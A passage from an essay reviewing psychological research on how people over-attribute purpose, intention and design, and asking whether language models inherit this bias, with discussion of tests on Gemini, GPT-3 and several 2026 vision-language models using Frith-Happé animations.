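# Do language models inherit the human tendency to see purpose, intention and design?

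## How people over-attribute purpose, intention and design

People often explain a thing by the purpose or function it serves, which is called a teleological explanation. For example, a kettle has a spout so that the water pours neatly. A mechanistic explanation instead gives the physical causes or parts that produce the thing. Purpose is the right kind of explanation for kettles, and most scientists accept it for hearts and eyes. But people also use it to explain rocks, rivers and clouds, see intentions in things that have no mind, and suspect design where there was none. Attributing purpose, agency or design where the evidence does not warrant it is called over-attribution, and psychologists have studied it for about eighty years. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from what people have written. Do they over-attribute too, and if so, did they learn to do so from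 that writing?

The answer is not obvious, because human writing contains both the bias and its correction. Kelemen, a psychologist at Boston University who did much of the work described below, notes that students keep the same misconceptions about natural selection even after instruction, and that many of these rest on the belief that organisms have their traits because the traits help them survive (Kelemen, 2012). A large collection of text includes the students' misconceptions, the textbook explanations, and psychologists' papers about the misconceptions. It probably also includes some of the test questions, since psychologists publish them. A language model trained on all of this text could plausibly produce any of it.

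A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that does come next becomes slightly more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the result is a base model, which continues a text in the way similar texts do. This procedure trains the model to predict what the writer put next, whether or not it is true. In fine-tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, example answers or ratings. A bias in a chatbot's answers could therefore come from either stage. If a chatbot doesn't show a bias, pretraining may never have instilled it, or fine-tuning may have covered it up.

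"Seeing purpose" also covers three tendencies that can occur separately. The first is a preference for explanations that cite a purpose. The second is agency attribution, which means treating something as having goals, intentions or other mental states. The third is designer inference, which means concluding that someone made or arranged a thing or pattern on purpose. A person can agree that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, which is an explanation by purpose, without thinking that trees intend to help or that anyone made them with animals in mind.

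### Purposes as explanations

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of the rocks, ponds and sand around them. She asked, for instance, why the rocks were so pointy, and offered a physical answer and a teleological one. The physical answer was that "bits of stuff piled up on top of one another" over a long time. The teleological answer for half the participants was that the rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and smash them, and for the other half it was so that animals could scratch an itch on them.

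Kelemen then repeated the study with new participants, who first heard a short account of how clouds form, free of any talk of purpose, and an instruction to think like a scientist. These are the shares of trials about nonliving things in which each group chose the purpose, where random choice would give 50%:

| Group (average age) | First study | After the lesson on clouds |
|---|---|---|
| First grade (7) | 71% | 68% |
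| Second grade (8) | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth grade (10) | 57% | 44% |
| Undergraduates | 11% | 11% |

The lesson made no statistically significant difference overall. The undergraduates did accept purposes in some cases. For the body parts of animals, they chose a function that served the animal itself 81% of the time in the first study, so they seem to have learned to limit where they see purpose.

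Wording matters in this kind of test. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, second graders preferred purposes for plants and physical causes for emeralds, which suggests that children are much more selective about where they see purpose. But Keil's purpose sentences used phrases such as "it helps there be more of them", and Kelemen objected that such phrases suit living things regardless of purpose. Her own sentences used a plain "so that". Anyone who writes test sentences for a language model faces the same problem.

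Growing up alone does not seem to remove the preference for purpose-based explanations. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, tested Romani adults in Romania to separate the effects of age and science schooling. Adults with little science schooling still accepted such explanations for nonliving nature. Kelemen's group, the Child Cognition Lab, has also reported the preference in patients with Alzheimer's disease and in children in China.

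If education hides the preference without removing it, the preference should return when people have no time to think. In 2009 Kelemen and a fellow psychologist, Evelyn Rosset, asked undergraduates to judge one-sentence explanations as good or bad. Some students had to answer very fast, some moderately fast, and some could take their time. The hurried students accepted more explanations that gave an unwarranted purpose. But they did not make more mistakes on the control sentences, as they would have if hurry had simply made them careless or readier to say yes.

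Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave a test of this kind to physical scientists at leading American universities. According to Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, 80 scientists judged 100 sentences, and those in the hurried group had 3.2 seconds for each. Thirty test sentences stated unwarranted purposes, such as "The Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". The other 70 were controls, some of which stated valid purposes (children wear mittens to keep their hands warm). Hurried scientists accepted 29% of the unwarranted purposes and unhurried ones 15%, according to Jarrett (2012), in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*, while students and members of the public accepted about half. Time pressure hardly affected the scientists' judgments of plain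 factual errors. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so the lower rate apparently comes from long education in general and has little to do with physics.

*Means to an end* (2025) again reports an effect of hurry. Students with two seconds to respond accepted 5.9 of nine such sentences on average, while students who had to wait ten seconds accepted 4.5. Even the slow group accepted half, whereas Kelemen's undergraduates chose a purpose for rocks and sand only 11% of the time. The items differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The format probably matters as well, because Kelemen put a physical explanation next to the purpose, while a sentence to mark true or false comes with no alternative. A language model could look heavily biased on one format and nearly unbiased on the other.

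### Intentions in shapes and in people

The classic demonstration of agency attribution is a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel (1944) made from cardboard cut-outs for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about near a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost purely geometrical description, and even she called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

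Viewers also agreed to a striking degree about what they saw. Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of its 36 members described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, bullying or something similar. Half of them described the film as a fight between two men over a woman. When a third group of 44 saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

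It is less clear whether this counts as over-attribution. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes by hand in ways that look like chasing and fighting, and they used such words in their own summary because a geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. They also did not show a comparison film in which shapes drift aimlessly, as the later Frith-Happé animations do. The experiment therefore gives no false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without a purpose, agent or face in which people still report one. It does show how readily people attribute intentions when motion suggests them.

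Even when the actor has a mind, people may assume too quickly that an action was intentional. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) used sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe arson or an accident. Participants who had to answer quickly judged more of these actions to be intentional. When participants in a second study described such actions in their own words, they tended to treat even typical accidents, such as breaking a vase, as intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume by default that every action is intentional, and need further thought to see one as an accident.

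The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the one about purposes. In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), speed made no difference to the judgments, and participants responded more quickly and consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. Eisenkoeck's thesis (2019) replicated Rosset's effect of time pressure, but its other tests did not support the idea that people quickly judge actions intentional by default and correct this with slower thought. On this evidence, a language model that failed to show Rosset's effect would not be clearly different from people.

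### A maker behind nature

Testing whether people infer a designer requires asking them about a maker, as Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) did in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*. Participants saw 120 pictures and pressed a key to say whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Forty pictures showed natural things, including a giraffe, a mountain and a hurricane. The rest were controls, which showed artifacts, cartoon characters, and geometrical shapes that always required a "no". Some participants were hurried and had 865 milliseconds per picture.

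Non-religious North Americans judged 22% of natural things to be purposefully made when they could take their time, and 38% when they were rushed. The share rose from 3% to 16% among members of American atheist organisations, from 12% to 22% among non-religious Finns, and from 64% to 80% among religious North Americans. To check whether rushed people were saying yes by mistake, Järnefelt and colleagues asked separate groups whether a *human* had made the same things. In those groups, the share rose from 1% to 4% among the atheists and from 3% to 8% among the Finns. Mistakes are therefore a small part of the atheists' rise, but could account for as much as half of the Finns'.

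Järnefelt and colleagues designed the studies to test two competing explanations. The first is that people absorb the idea that the world was made from religious talk around them, until it becomes automatic. The second is that the idea grows out of ways of thinking that develop early in everyone and that later disbelief does not fully remove. The results for atheists favour the second explanation, though Järnefelt and colleagues conclude that both play a part. Kelemen told Bostonia that people have strong predispositions to form such beliefs, and that physical, social and cultural surroundings bring them out, but she does not call the tendency innate.

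If people learn from how others talk to see purpose, intention and design, a language model could pick up the bias directly, because pretraining consists almost entirely of exposure to what people say. If the bias instead depends on how infants develop, a model could acquire it only indirectly, from its effects on what people have written.

### How closely the three go together

Kelemen's own theory links the tendencies to see purpose, intention and design. By about twelve months, infants understand that people act towards goals, and most of the objects around them, such as spoons and diapers, are there because somebody uses them. Without a better explanation for rocks and rivers, children explain them the same way. On this view, seeing purpose in nature is a by-product of thinking about intentions, and it may bring with it a vague idea of a designer.

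In three large online studies reported in *The Design Stance, Intentional Stance, and Teleological Beliefs About Biological and Nonbiological Natural Entities*, a tendency to anthropomorphise and a belief in supernatural agents each independently predicted how far people accepted contested purposes in nature. A general readiness to accept false explanations did not account for the link with supernatural belief. Järnefelt and colleagues found that people who agreed with statements such as "Nature is a powerful being" more often judged natural things to be made, even after controlling for belief in God. In *Teleology and the intentions of supernatural agents*, Roberts, Wastell and Polito found that time pressure raised acceptance of purposes among non-religious people but made no significant difference among the highly religious, who presumably had less need to suppress such explanations.

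These findings are all correlational, and the one attempt to test the link experimentally was inconclusive. *Means to an end* also describes an exercise meant to put students in a teleological frame of mind before they judged stories in which someone causes harm by accident or tries to cause harm and fails. The exercise did not make students more likely to misjudge what the person had intended. But it also had the opposite of its intended effect, because students who did it accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than the control group, so the result is weak evidence about what more teleological thinking would do. The three tendencies are related in people, though the strength of the relationship is unknown and the reasons for it are disputed. They may not be related at all in a language model, so a test of one cannot replace tests of the others.

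### What an accepted sentence means

The sentence tests assume that someone who accepts "clouds are for raining" holds a mistaken belief about why clouds exist. *Teleological reasoning about nature*, by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, disputes that assumption. They begin with the puzzles of why schoolchildren would confuse animate beings with artifacts when infants can already tell them apart, and why Indigenous people, who know more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults, would be muddled about how nature works.

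They answer that such sentences may express a relation between things from the point of view of one of them. For a thirsty animal, clouds are for raining, and for a jay, pine trees are for nesting in. Jays also eat harmful insects and spread pine seeds, and pines do poorly where the birds have left. Someone who agrees that pines grow in the Californian mountains because they are homes for birds may be thinking of this relationship, not of a designer. On this account, Western schooling teaches children to consider things in isolation, and the drop in teleological answers with age partly reflects that training.

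This reading fits a rock that animals scratch themselves on better than a rock that is pointy so that nobody smashes it, because in the second case the rock itself benefits. Kelemen's first graders chose such self-serving answers for nonliving things more often (78%) than answers about use to others (63%). The reading also doesn't explain answers to the question Järnefelt and colleagues asked, which explicitly mentions a maker. If people accepted these explanations only because they saw relations, it would be odd for belief in supernatural agents to predict acceptance, though some people may both see relations and believe in such agents.

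Still, the objection weakens any test that just counts accepted sentences. Someone who answers "true" might believe in design, understand ecology, or read "so that" loosely as "with the result that". The count is a false-alarm rate only if people answer for the first reason. A language model might also accept a sentence because it resembles common phrasing. People who know exactly how ozone forms will write that the ozone layer protects the Earth. A better test would present a physical explanation alongside the purpose and include a separate question about whether anyone intended the result. It could also check whether the same respondent accepts several purposes for one thing, as ojalehto and colleagues would expect if purposes belong to relations between things.

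### What it would take to inherit the bias

A language model has inherited this tendency if it shows the bias, the bias follows the human pattern, and the model learned it from human text.

A person or model shows the bias if they accept unwarranted purposes, agents or designers more often than comparable control items. A model that marks every sentence true may agree that rocks are pointy so that itchy animals can scratch themselves, but it doesn't show the bias because it accepts the control items just as often.

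Educated adults explain an animal's neck by its purpose but mostly reject such explanations for a rock. When hurried, they accept more of these explanations but stay accurate on control questions. They are more inclined to think that some being made a mountain than that a person did. A model has no exact counterpart to hurry, and comparing its immediate answers with those it gives after written reasoning is a loose analogy at best. Still, a model whose errors fell in quite different places from human ones would have a bias of its own rather than an inherited one.

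The causal condition is the hardest to establish, because resemblance alone cannot show it. Fine-tuning might have introduced the bias if the people rating answers preferred explanations that cite a purpose. Or the learning problem might produce it, because assuming that things have goals is a simple way to predict how many of them behave, and any system that has to predict from little evidence might come to rely on that assumption too much. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, change the training text and see whether the bias changes with it, or study systems never trained on general human prose. For example, if a network trained only on photographs finds faces in clouds, it makes a mistake that people make too, but it cannot have learned it from text.

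## Whether models prefer purposes to mechanisms as explanations

The most direct test so far is Helena Kędra's bachelor's thesis, *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, which she defended at the University of Warsaw in June 2026. Kędra had two models from Google's Gemini family evaluate explanations for fictional biological traits. The models strongly preferred mechanistic explanations, and Kędra concludes that they do not reproduce the human bias. No published study seems to have given a language model Kelemen's own sentences about rocks, clouds and ozone, in any language, and scored the answers against control sentences, so the direct evidence is limited to this thesis.

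### What makes a purpose convincing

Kędra's experiments build on a theory about why purposes appeal to people. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018) tested the theory on 852 American adults. It holds that people judge these explanations by structure-function fit, which is how well a thing's form suits its proposed function. People quickly reject the idea that animals grow fur because they need to smell things, since fur is no use for smelling. The idea that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe is also false, but it is harder to reject because oxygen suits breathing so well. Fit is a sensible guide, since a good fit rarely comes about by chance, but it can mislead. Noses, for example, are good at holding up glasses but did not evolve to do it.

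In the first of five experiments, 201 people each rated one explanation for a trait of an invented animal, such as the large paws of the "yugren". Every explanation appealed to natural selection, but some described the process in much more detail. Half of the explanations also named a function (large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground). People found the more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was named, but the extra detail made no significant difference when one was.

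In the second experiment, participants compared two explanations and rated which was more satisfying, on a scale from −3 (strongly preferring the less detailed one) to 3 (strongly preferring the more detailed one). Naming a function lowered the preference for detail by 1.8 points, while adding a similar sentence unrelated to function did not significantly lower it. Even the empty statement that a trait "serves an important function" lowered it by about a point. In a follow-up, Liquin and Lombrozo replaced natural selection with an invented gene and its proteins, and the preference for detail fell from 0.92 to 0.02 when a function was mentioned.

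They then varied fit to test whether it was responsible. Some people read that yugrens' large paws help them balance, and others read that the paws help them detect nearby predators. People's ratings of fit were a better predictor of which explanation they preferred than their ratings of how good the trait was or how much the function mattered for survival, reproduction or attracting mates. Fit accounted for 23% of the variation in preferences, leaving most of it unexplained.

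On average, though, people in these experiments preferred the explanation with more mechanism. The mean score in the second experiment was 1.53 on the side of detail. Liquin and Lombrozo had excluded people who did not believe that non-human living things evolved, which probably contributed to this preference. The pull of purposes shows in these materials because people care less about mechanism once they have been given a function. A preference for mechanistic explanations is therefore not enough to show that a model behaves differently from a person.

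### What the Gemini result can establish

Kędra asked four questions:

- whether the models prefer teleological or mechanistic explanations;
- whether information about function makes them less sensitive to mechanistic detail;
- whether a poor fit makes a purpose less appealing;
- whether the models distinguish a function that merely sounds right from one that is causally adequate, meaning that it could really account for the trait.

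The public abstract clearly answers three of these questions. The models preferred mechanisms, and they were sensitive to both fit and causal adequacy. The abstract contains no result for the question about mechanistic detail, which would allow the closest comparison with Liquin and Lombrozo's participants.

The university restricts access to the full text, and the abstract contains no numbers. Outsiders cannot check how strong the preference was, which two Gemini models Kędra used, how many times the models answered each question, or whether they reasoned in writing first. Outsiders also cannot check whether any people took the same test or the human comparison comes entirely from earlier papers.

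The exact wording of the explanations matters most. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that earlier studies found adults would rather hear that eyes exist so that people and animals can see than that they exist because special cells combine to produce them. But the explanation about cells is poor because it leaves out why bodies have such cells at all. An account of how animals with slightly better eyes left more offspring is much better, and many people might choose it over the purpose. If Kędra's mechanisms were more like this account, the models may have preferred them because they were better explanations.

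The wording of the question can also affect the result. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, found that people take "why" to mean "what for" when the question is about an animal or an artifact, but "how" when it is about a nonliving natural thing. Someone who picks the purpose of a yugren's paws as the explanation may therefore have taken "why" to mean "what for". A model that interprets the same "why" as a request for causes would pick the mechanism, even if it agreed with the person about everything that happened to the yugren. Asking "what are the paws for?" and "how did yugrens come to have large paws?" separately would remove most of this ambiguity.

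People don't always prefer purposes either. Berson and Feigenson, in *Core knowledge influences explanatory reasoning in children and infants*, suggest that children in earlier studies may have preferred purposes for natural events because they knew little about them. The preschoolers in their own study strongly preferred mechanistic explanations of simple physical events, which even infants know something about. A language model has read far more biology than any preschooler or undergraduate, so its preference for mechanisms might come from knowledge. If so, a bias toward purposes would be more likely to appear in subjects the model knows little about.

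The thesis measures a preference between types of explanation, but it does not obviously measure over-attribution, which requires cases where the purpose is unwarranted. An invented animal has no evolutionary history unless the experimenter supplies one, and without that history, preferring a purpose for its paws is not a mistake. I would read the thesis differently if the traits were real.

### Sorting things by what they are for

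An older experiment seems at first to contradict Kędra's. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave two early language models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, stories in which scientists try to turn one thing into another. In one story, a chicken still looks like a chicken afterwards, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. The model then had to say whether the animal was a chicken or a worm.

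GPT-3 mostly classified things by their function. Changing a thing's function made the model 80 percentage points more likely to call the result a new thing, compared with 11 points for changing its appearance. When the stories also specified what the thing was made of, function outweighed material by 74 points for artifacts and 59 points for living things, but by only 7 points for nonliving natural things such as clouds and soil. BLOOM showed the same tendency much more weakly, and many of its answers were too unclear to use.

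Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that language alone may be enough to transmit the belief that a thing's purpose makes it what it is. This is relevant to inheritance because a model with no experience of chickens must have learned the association from text. But sorting things by function is different from explaining them by function. A person can identify a worm by what it does to soil without thinking that worms exist in order to do it. Likewise, GPT-3 might well have given purposes great weight in sorting things and still rejected them as explanations of rocks. Zhang and colleagues also obtained the functions by asking GPT-3 questions such as "What is the purpose of a chicken?", whose wording presupposes a purpose. And because the stories have no correct answer, they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

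### Scoring against control items

For their test of hurried undergraduates, Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, used unwarranted purposes such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" alongside false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". The simplest measure of bias is the share of unwarranted purposes that a model accepts minus the share of false physical statements that it accepts. The three models in this table are invented, to show how the scoring works:

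| Invented model | Unwarranted purposes accepted | False physical statements accepted | Valid purposes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| C | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Model A accepts 60% of the unwarranted purposes and 10% of the false physical statements. This 50-point difference is a teleological bias. Model B accepts just as many purposes, but its difference is only 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 16 points with 20 sentences of each kind. Model B tends to accept false statements of both kinds. Model C rejects even warranted purposes, as the last column shows, including the idea that children wear mittens to keep their hands warm. Avoiding all purposes is also a bias, although Model C's other scores make it look the most accurate of the three. A model like C could in principle produce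 the preference for mechanisms that Kędra found, but the Gemini models' sensitivity to fit suggests that they did not treat all purposes alike.

People do show a bias on this measure. In their fifth experiment, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 171 adults the kind of 100-sentence test that Kelemen's group had given to physical scientists. The participants accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes, but made errors on only 10% of the control sentences without a time limit and 20% with about four seconds for each. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and 2.1 without it, and the relationship was much the same for living and nonliving things. A model with a human-like bias should therefore accept more of the sentences that people rate high in fit than of those they rate low.

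Even with controls, the comparison can mislead because some false statements sound much more plausible than others. Plenty of people have written about the Sun's warmth and life, but hardly anyone has written that hills form because floodwater freezes. A model could accept the sentence about the Sun because it sounds familiar, even if the model has no preference for purposes. A fairer control would be a popular physical misconception, such as the idea that summer comes because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

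A study of a different bias shows how much controls can change the interpretation of a result. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) uses "teleological bias" for the assumption that people achieve what they set out to do. A carpenter who was building a gazebo may not have built one, whereas athletes who were running did run. Ma and Miyao gave seven fairly small open models sentences of both kinds, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the possible answers. Six of the seven wrongly answered "true" to 94–100% of the sentences like the one about the gazebo. But all seven also answered "true" to 97–100% of the sentences like the one about running, where it was correct, so the errors may reflect a general tendency to answer "true" rather than an assumption that people achieve their goals.

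Ma and Miyao suspect that most of the models follow a crude rule that if someone was doing a thing, they did it. Models could follow this rule without any special belief about goals. But there is some evidence that the type of goal matters. When the sentence added that something had interrupted the action, the models correctly rejected completion for 46% of verbs of movement towards a place, such as crossing, but only 18% of verbs of creation, such as building. A rule that ignored meaning would not produce that gap. The study also has no human comparison, and people may often assume that the gazebo got built.

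In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model always assumed the action was completed, while a model about twenty times larger correctly answered "unknown" to 91% of the gazebo-type sentences. A bias in a small model may therefore be weak evidence of how the large models that most people use behave.

A tendency to answer "no" more often than "yes" is just as troublesome. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports this tendency in language models' responses to moral dilemmas. If a model were given a list of purposes to accept or reject, the tendency alone would make it look free of teleological bias. Asking "Is this explanation wrong?" in half of the trials would help to expose the problem.

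### Test items in the training text

Psychologists usually label these test sentences as scientifically unwarranted when they publish them, so a model may have been trained on both the test and its answers. It could then reject "rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them" and still accept a new purpose-based explanation of why sand dunes are curved.

Exposure to research on the bias could also push a model towards it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Language models showed it even when the text they were given explicitly described it as a bias. When the prompt contained a detailed scientific report, the size of the bias in the report predicted the size of the bias in the model's answers. If the same happens with purposes, a model might learn to accept unwarranted explanations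 from psychologists' descriptions of the bias rather than from text by people who hold it. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih put the reports in the prompt, and a few papers in an enormous training collection may have much less effect.

Fictional traits can avoid the problem if they are new, because no model can have memorised them. Liquin and Lombrozo's yugrens have been in print since 2018, and it is unclear from Kędra's abstract whether the thesis reuses them. New fictional items can also have a right answer if the story supplies the history. For example, a story might say that a meteorite made a crater on a lifeless planet, rain filled it, and animals arrived a million years later and drank from it. Explaining the lake by the animals' need for water would then be a mistake.

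### Scientific language and legitimate purposes

Developers tune assistants to give informed and careful answers, and in biology such answers tend to mention genes and selection. A model may therefore choose a mechanistic explanation because of its vocabulary. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) suggests that vocabulary can affect models' choices. Adults in 24 countries favoured a scientist over a spiritual leader as a source of obscure New-Age statements. Language models favoured the spiritual leader, and switched to the scientist only when the statements used words from physics. An experimenter could easily test whether vocabulary also affects the choice between mechanisms and purposes, by writing the mechanism in plain words ("bits of stuff piled up") and the purpose in technical ones ("to minimise abrasion by large herbivores"), then checking whether models still prefer the mechanism.

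Biology is also an awkward place to look for the bias, because explanations that appeal to purpose are partly legitimate there. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, argues that explaining a feature by what it does is part of explaining it by natural selection. Saying that dolphins have streamlined bodies in order to swim fast is a good explanation if it means that fast swimming gave their ancestors an advantage and selection therefore kept the shape, but a bad one if it means that animals get whatever features they need. For Kampourakis the misconception is the assumption of design, and a student who says "in order to" may or may not be making it.

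A model that prefers mechanisms in biology may thus be stricter than a biologist. It might also behave quite differently with rocks and rivers, where natural selection cannot justify an explanation by purpose. Kelemen's undergraduates treated animals' bodies and nonliving things very differently, and the Gemini experiments covered only biological traits.

### Answers without time to think

People show more of the bias when hurried, so a model that answers without time pressure may be comparable only to the unhurried group. However, the evidence for this effect in people is mixed. Unlike Kelemen and Rosset, Liquin and Lombrozo found that hurry increased errors on the control sentences about as much as acceptance of purposes, as if people had just become less accurate. The difference may be because Liquin and Lombrozo's participants had less practice and no breaks, and because Kelemen's group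 had excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the controls wrong.

Ma and Miyao compared models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning. Their result calls for caution in using this comparison as a substitute for time pressure. With step-by-step reasoning, Google's small Gemma 2 model cut its false conclusions about unfinished actions from 94% to 2%, but its correct answers about activities such as running also fell, from 100% to 15%. Reasoning had mostly made the model less likely to draw any conclusion. If a model accepted fewer purposes after reasoning, the experimenter would need to check whether it also accepted fewer true statements.

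Asking the model to play a hurried undergraduate is unlikely to work either. In another experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, models given the profiles of real participants matched their initial confidence in religious and scientific beliefs. When an expert then called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery", people became less confident in their religious beliefs, but the models playing them did not.

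Base models would be more informative, since they lack the later training that makes assistants sound scientific. They are harder to question. Given a sentence and the words "true or false?", a base model may just continue with another exam question. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against taking failures of this sort, which come from the demands of the test, as evidence that a model lacks an ability. The experimenter can avoid the question by comparing probabilities. After "The rocks were pointy", the model assigns some probability to the continuation "so that animals wouldn't sit on them" and some to "because bits of stuff piled up over a long time". The measure is

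log P(purpose | rocks) − log P(mechanism | rocks),

where P is the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Longer and rarer phrases get lower probabilities whatever they mean, so the experimenter would subtract the same difference measured after a neutral opening. The same calculation for false physical explanations would serve as the control. Running it on a base model and on the assistant made from it would show whether the assistant's preference for mechanisms was already there after pretraining.

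## Whether models see intentions in moving shapes

Whether models also attribute agency is a separate question. Psychologists often study whether people do by showing them films of moving shapes. The Frith-Happé animations, which the psychologists Abell, Happé and Frith published in 2000, include a comparison film of aimless movement, which Heider and Simmel did not have.

The set has twelve silent clips of a large red triangle and a small blue one. In four, which I will call the mental clips, one triangle tries to affect what the other thinks or feels, for example by coaxing, mocking or tricking it. In the four goal clips, the triangles' actions are simpler. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* lists them as dancing, chasing, fighting and leading. In the four random clips, the triangles drift and bounce off the walls.

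Viewers describe each clip in their own words, and raters score each description for intentionality (0 to 5) and appropriateness (0 to 3). For intentionality, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task*, give "they just move around" as an example of a 0 and "the big triangle tries to persuade the small triangle" as a 5. According to *Windows to the Social Mind*, scores between these rise as descriptions go from the movement of one triangle to the actions of both, and then to their states of mind. Appropriateness measures how well the description fits the clip's script. For a clip of random movement, the appropriate description is that nothing much is going on.

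A viewer who describes the coaxing clip as "two triangles moving near a box" has missed an intention that the animators put there. Over-attribution is the opposite error of seeing an intention that isn't there, such as saying that a drifting triangle is sulking. A viewer who tells a love story every time misses no intentions but is wrong about all four random clips. Writing "they just move around" every time avoids false attributions, but only by missing every real intention. A low score on the mental clips therefore can't show that a model is free of the human bias.

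### What nine models missed

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used the twelve clips to test nine models that accept images. They showed the models each clip, which lasts about twenty seconds, as a single picture made of sixteen evenly spaced frames, numbered in order. They asked the models to describe what happens in the animation, using a prompt that contained no words about minds or intentions.

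Three cheaper models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, then scored the descriptions. They received each clip's type and script, as the human raters in the original research did, but not the name of the model that wrote the description.

On the mental clips, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intentionality and 0.94 for appropriateness. The typical adults in a 2002 study by Castelli and colleagues averaged 4.3 and 1.7. Zhang and colleagues treat each pair of scores as a point on a plane and measure the straight line between them:

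√((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = √(3.96 + 0.58) ≈ 2.13

Most of that gap comes from intentionality, where the models fell two points short on a five-point scale. They scored 1.97 on the goal clips, so they described teasing and persuading in barely more mental terms than chasing.

All nine models scored below typical adults on both measures, but the gap varied widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to the adults, with scores of 3.08 and 1.42 and a distance of 1.25. Grok 4.3 was furthest away, with scores of 1.00 and 0.17 and a distance of 3.64. Its intentionality score of 1.00 means that it described these clips in almost purely physical terms.

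Castelli and colleagues also published an average for a group of autistic adults, 2.9 and 0.5, only 0.73 from the models' average. Zhang and colleagues use it as a reference score and do not diagnose any model with autism. The resemblance is loose, since the models attributed less intention than that group and described the plots more accurately.

### False intentions in the random clips

The random clips test over-attribution, and on these the models averaged 0.92 for intentionality and 2.57 for appropriateness. Zhang and colleagues report the human comparison as distances, but they give enough of them to work out the average for typical adults, which is 0.5 for intentionality and 1.8 for appropriateness. The distance between the two averages is then √(0.42² + 0.77²) ≈ 0.88, which matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues give.

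The models' 0.92 is therefore above the score of typical adults. On average, the models saw less intention than people where the animators had put it and slightly more where they had not. The same method recovers each model's score on the random clips:

| Average intentionality | Mental clips | Random clips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 2.42 |
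| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 0.75 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Eight of the nine models scored higher than typical adults for false intentions on the random clips, though three of them by less than a tenth of a point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for more than half of the excess. Gemini 3.5 Flash shows why the two errors need separate scores, because it came closest to people on the mental clips but had the second-highest score for false intentions. Its appropriateness score on the random clips was only 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all got the full 3.0, which is better than typical adults.

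I would not put much weight on the gap between 0.92 and 0.5. There are only four random clips, so a model that matched people on three of them and scored 1.7 points higher on the fourth would produce the whole gap. The scores are also low, and an average near 1 suggests talk of purposeful movement more than talk of beliefs or feelings. The two published human groups differ by nearly as much, since the autistic adults' average on these clips works out at 0.8.

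The last column of the table is more reliable. Typical adults' scores for the mental and random clips differed by 3.8 points, and the best model's differed by 2.42. Poor separation alone can make a model appear to see too little intention in the mental clips and too much in the random ones. For example, a model that can't make out the pictures at all might write "one triangle seems to be following the other" for every clip. If that sentence earns a 2, the model scores well below people on the mental clips and well above them on the random ones, even though it has no bias towards or away from seeing intentions.

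### Backwards frames and single frames

Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests that show how much the models relied on the movement. They ran each test once per clip on four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3).

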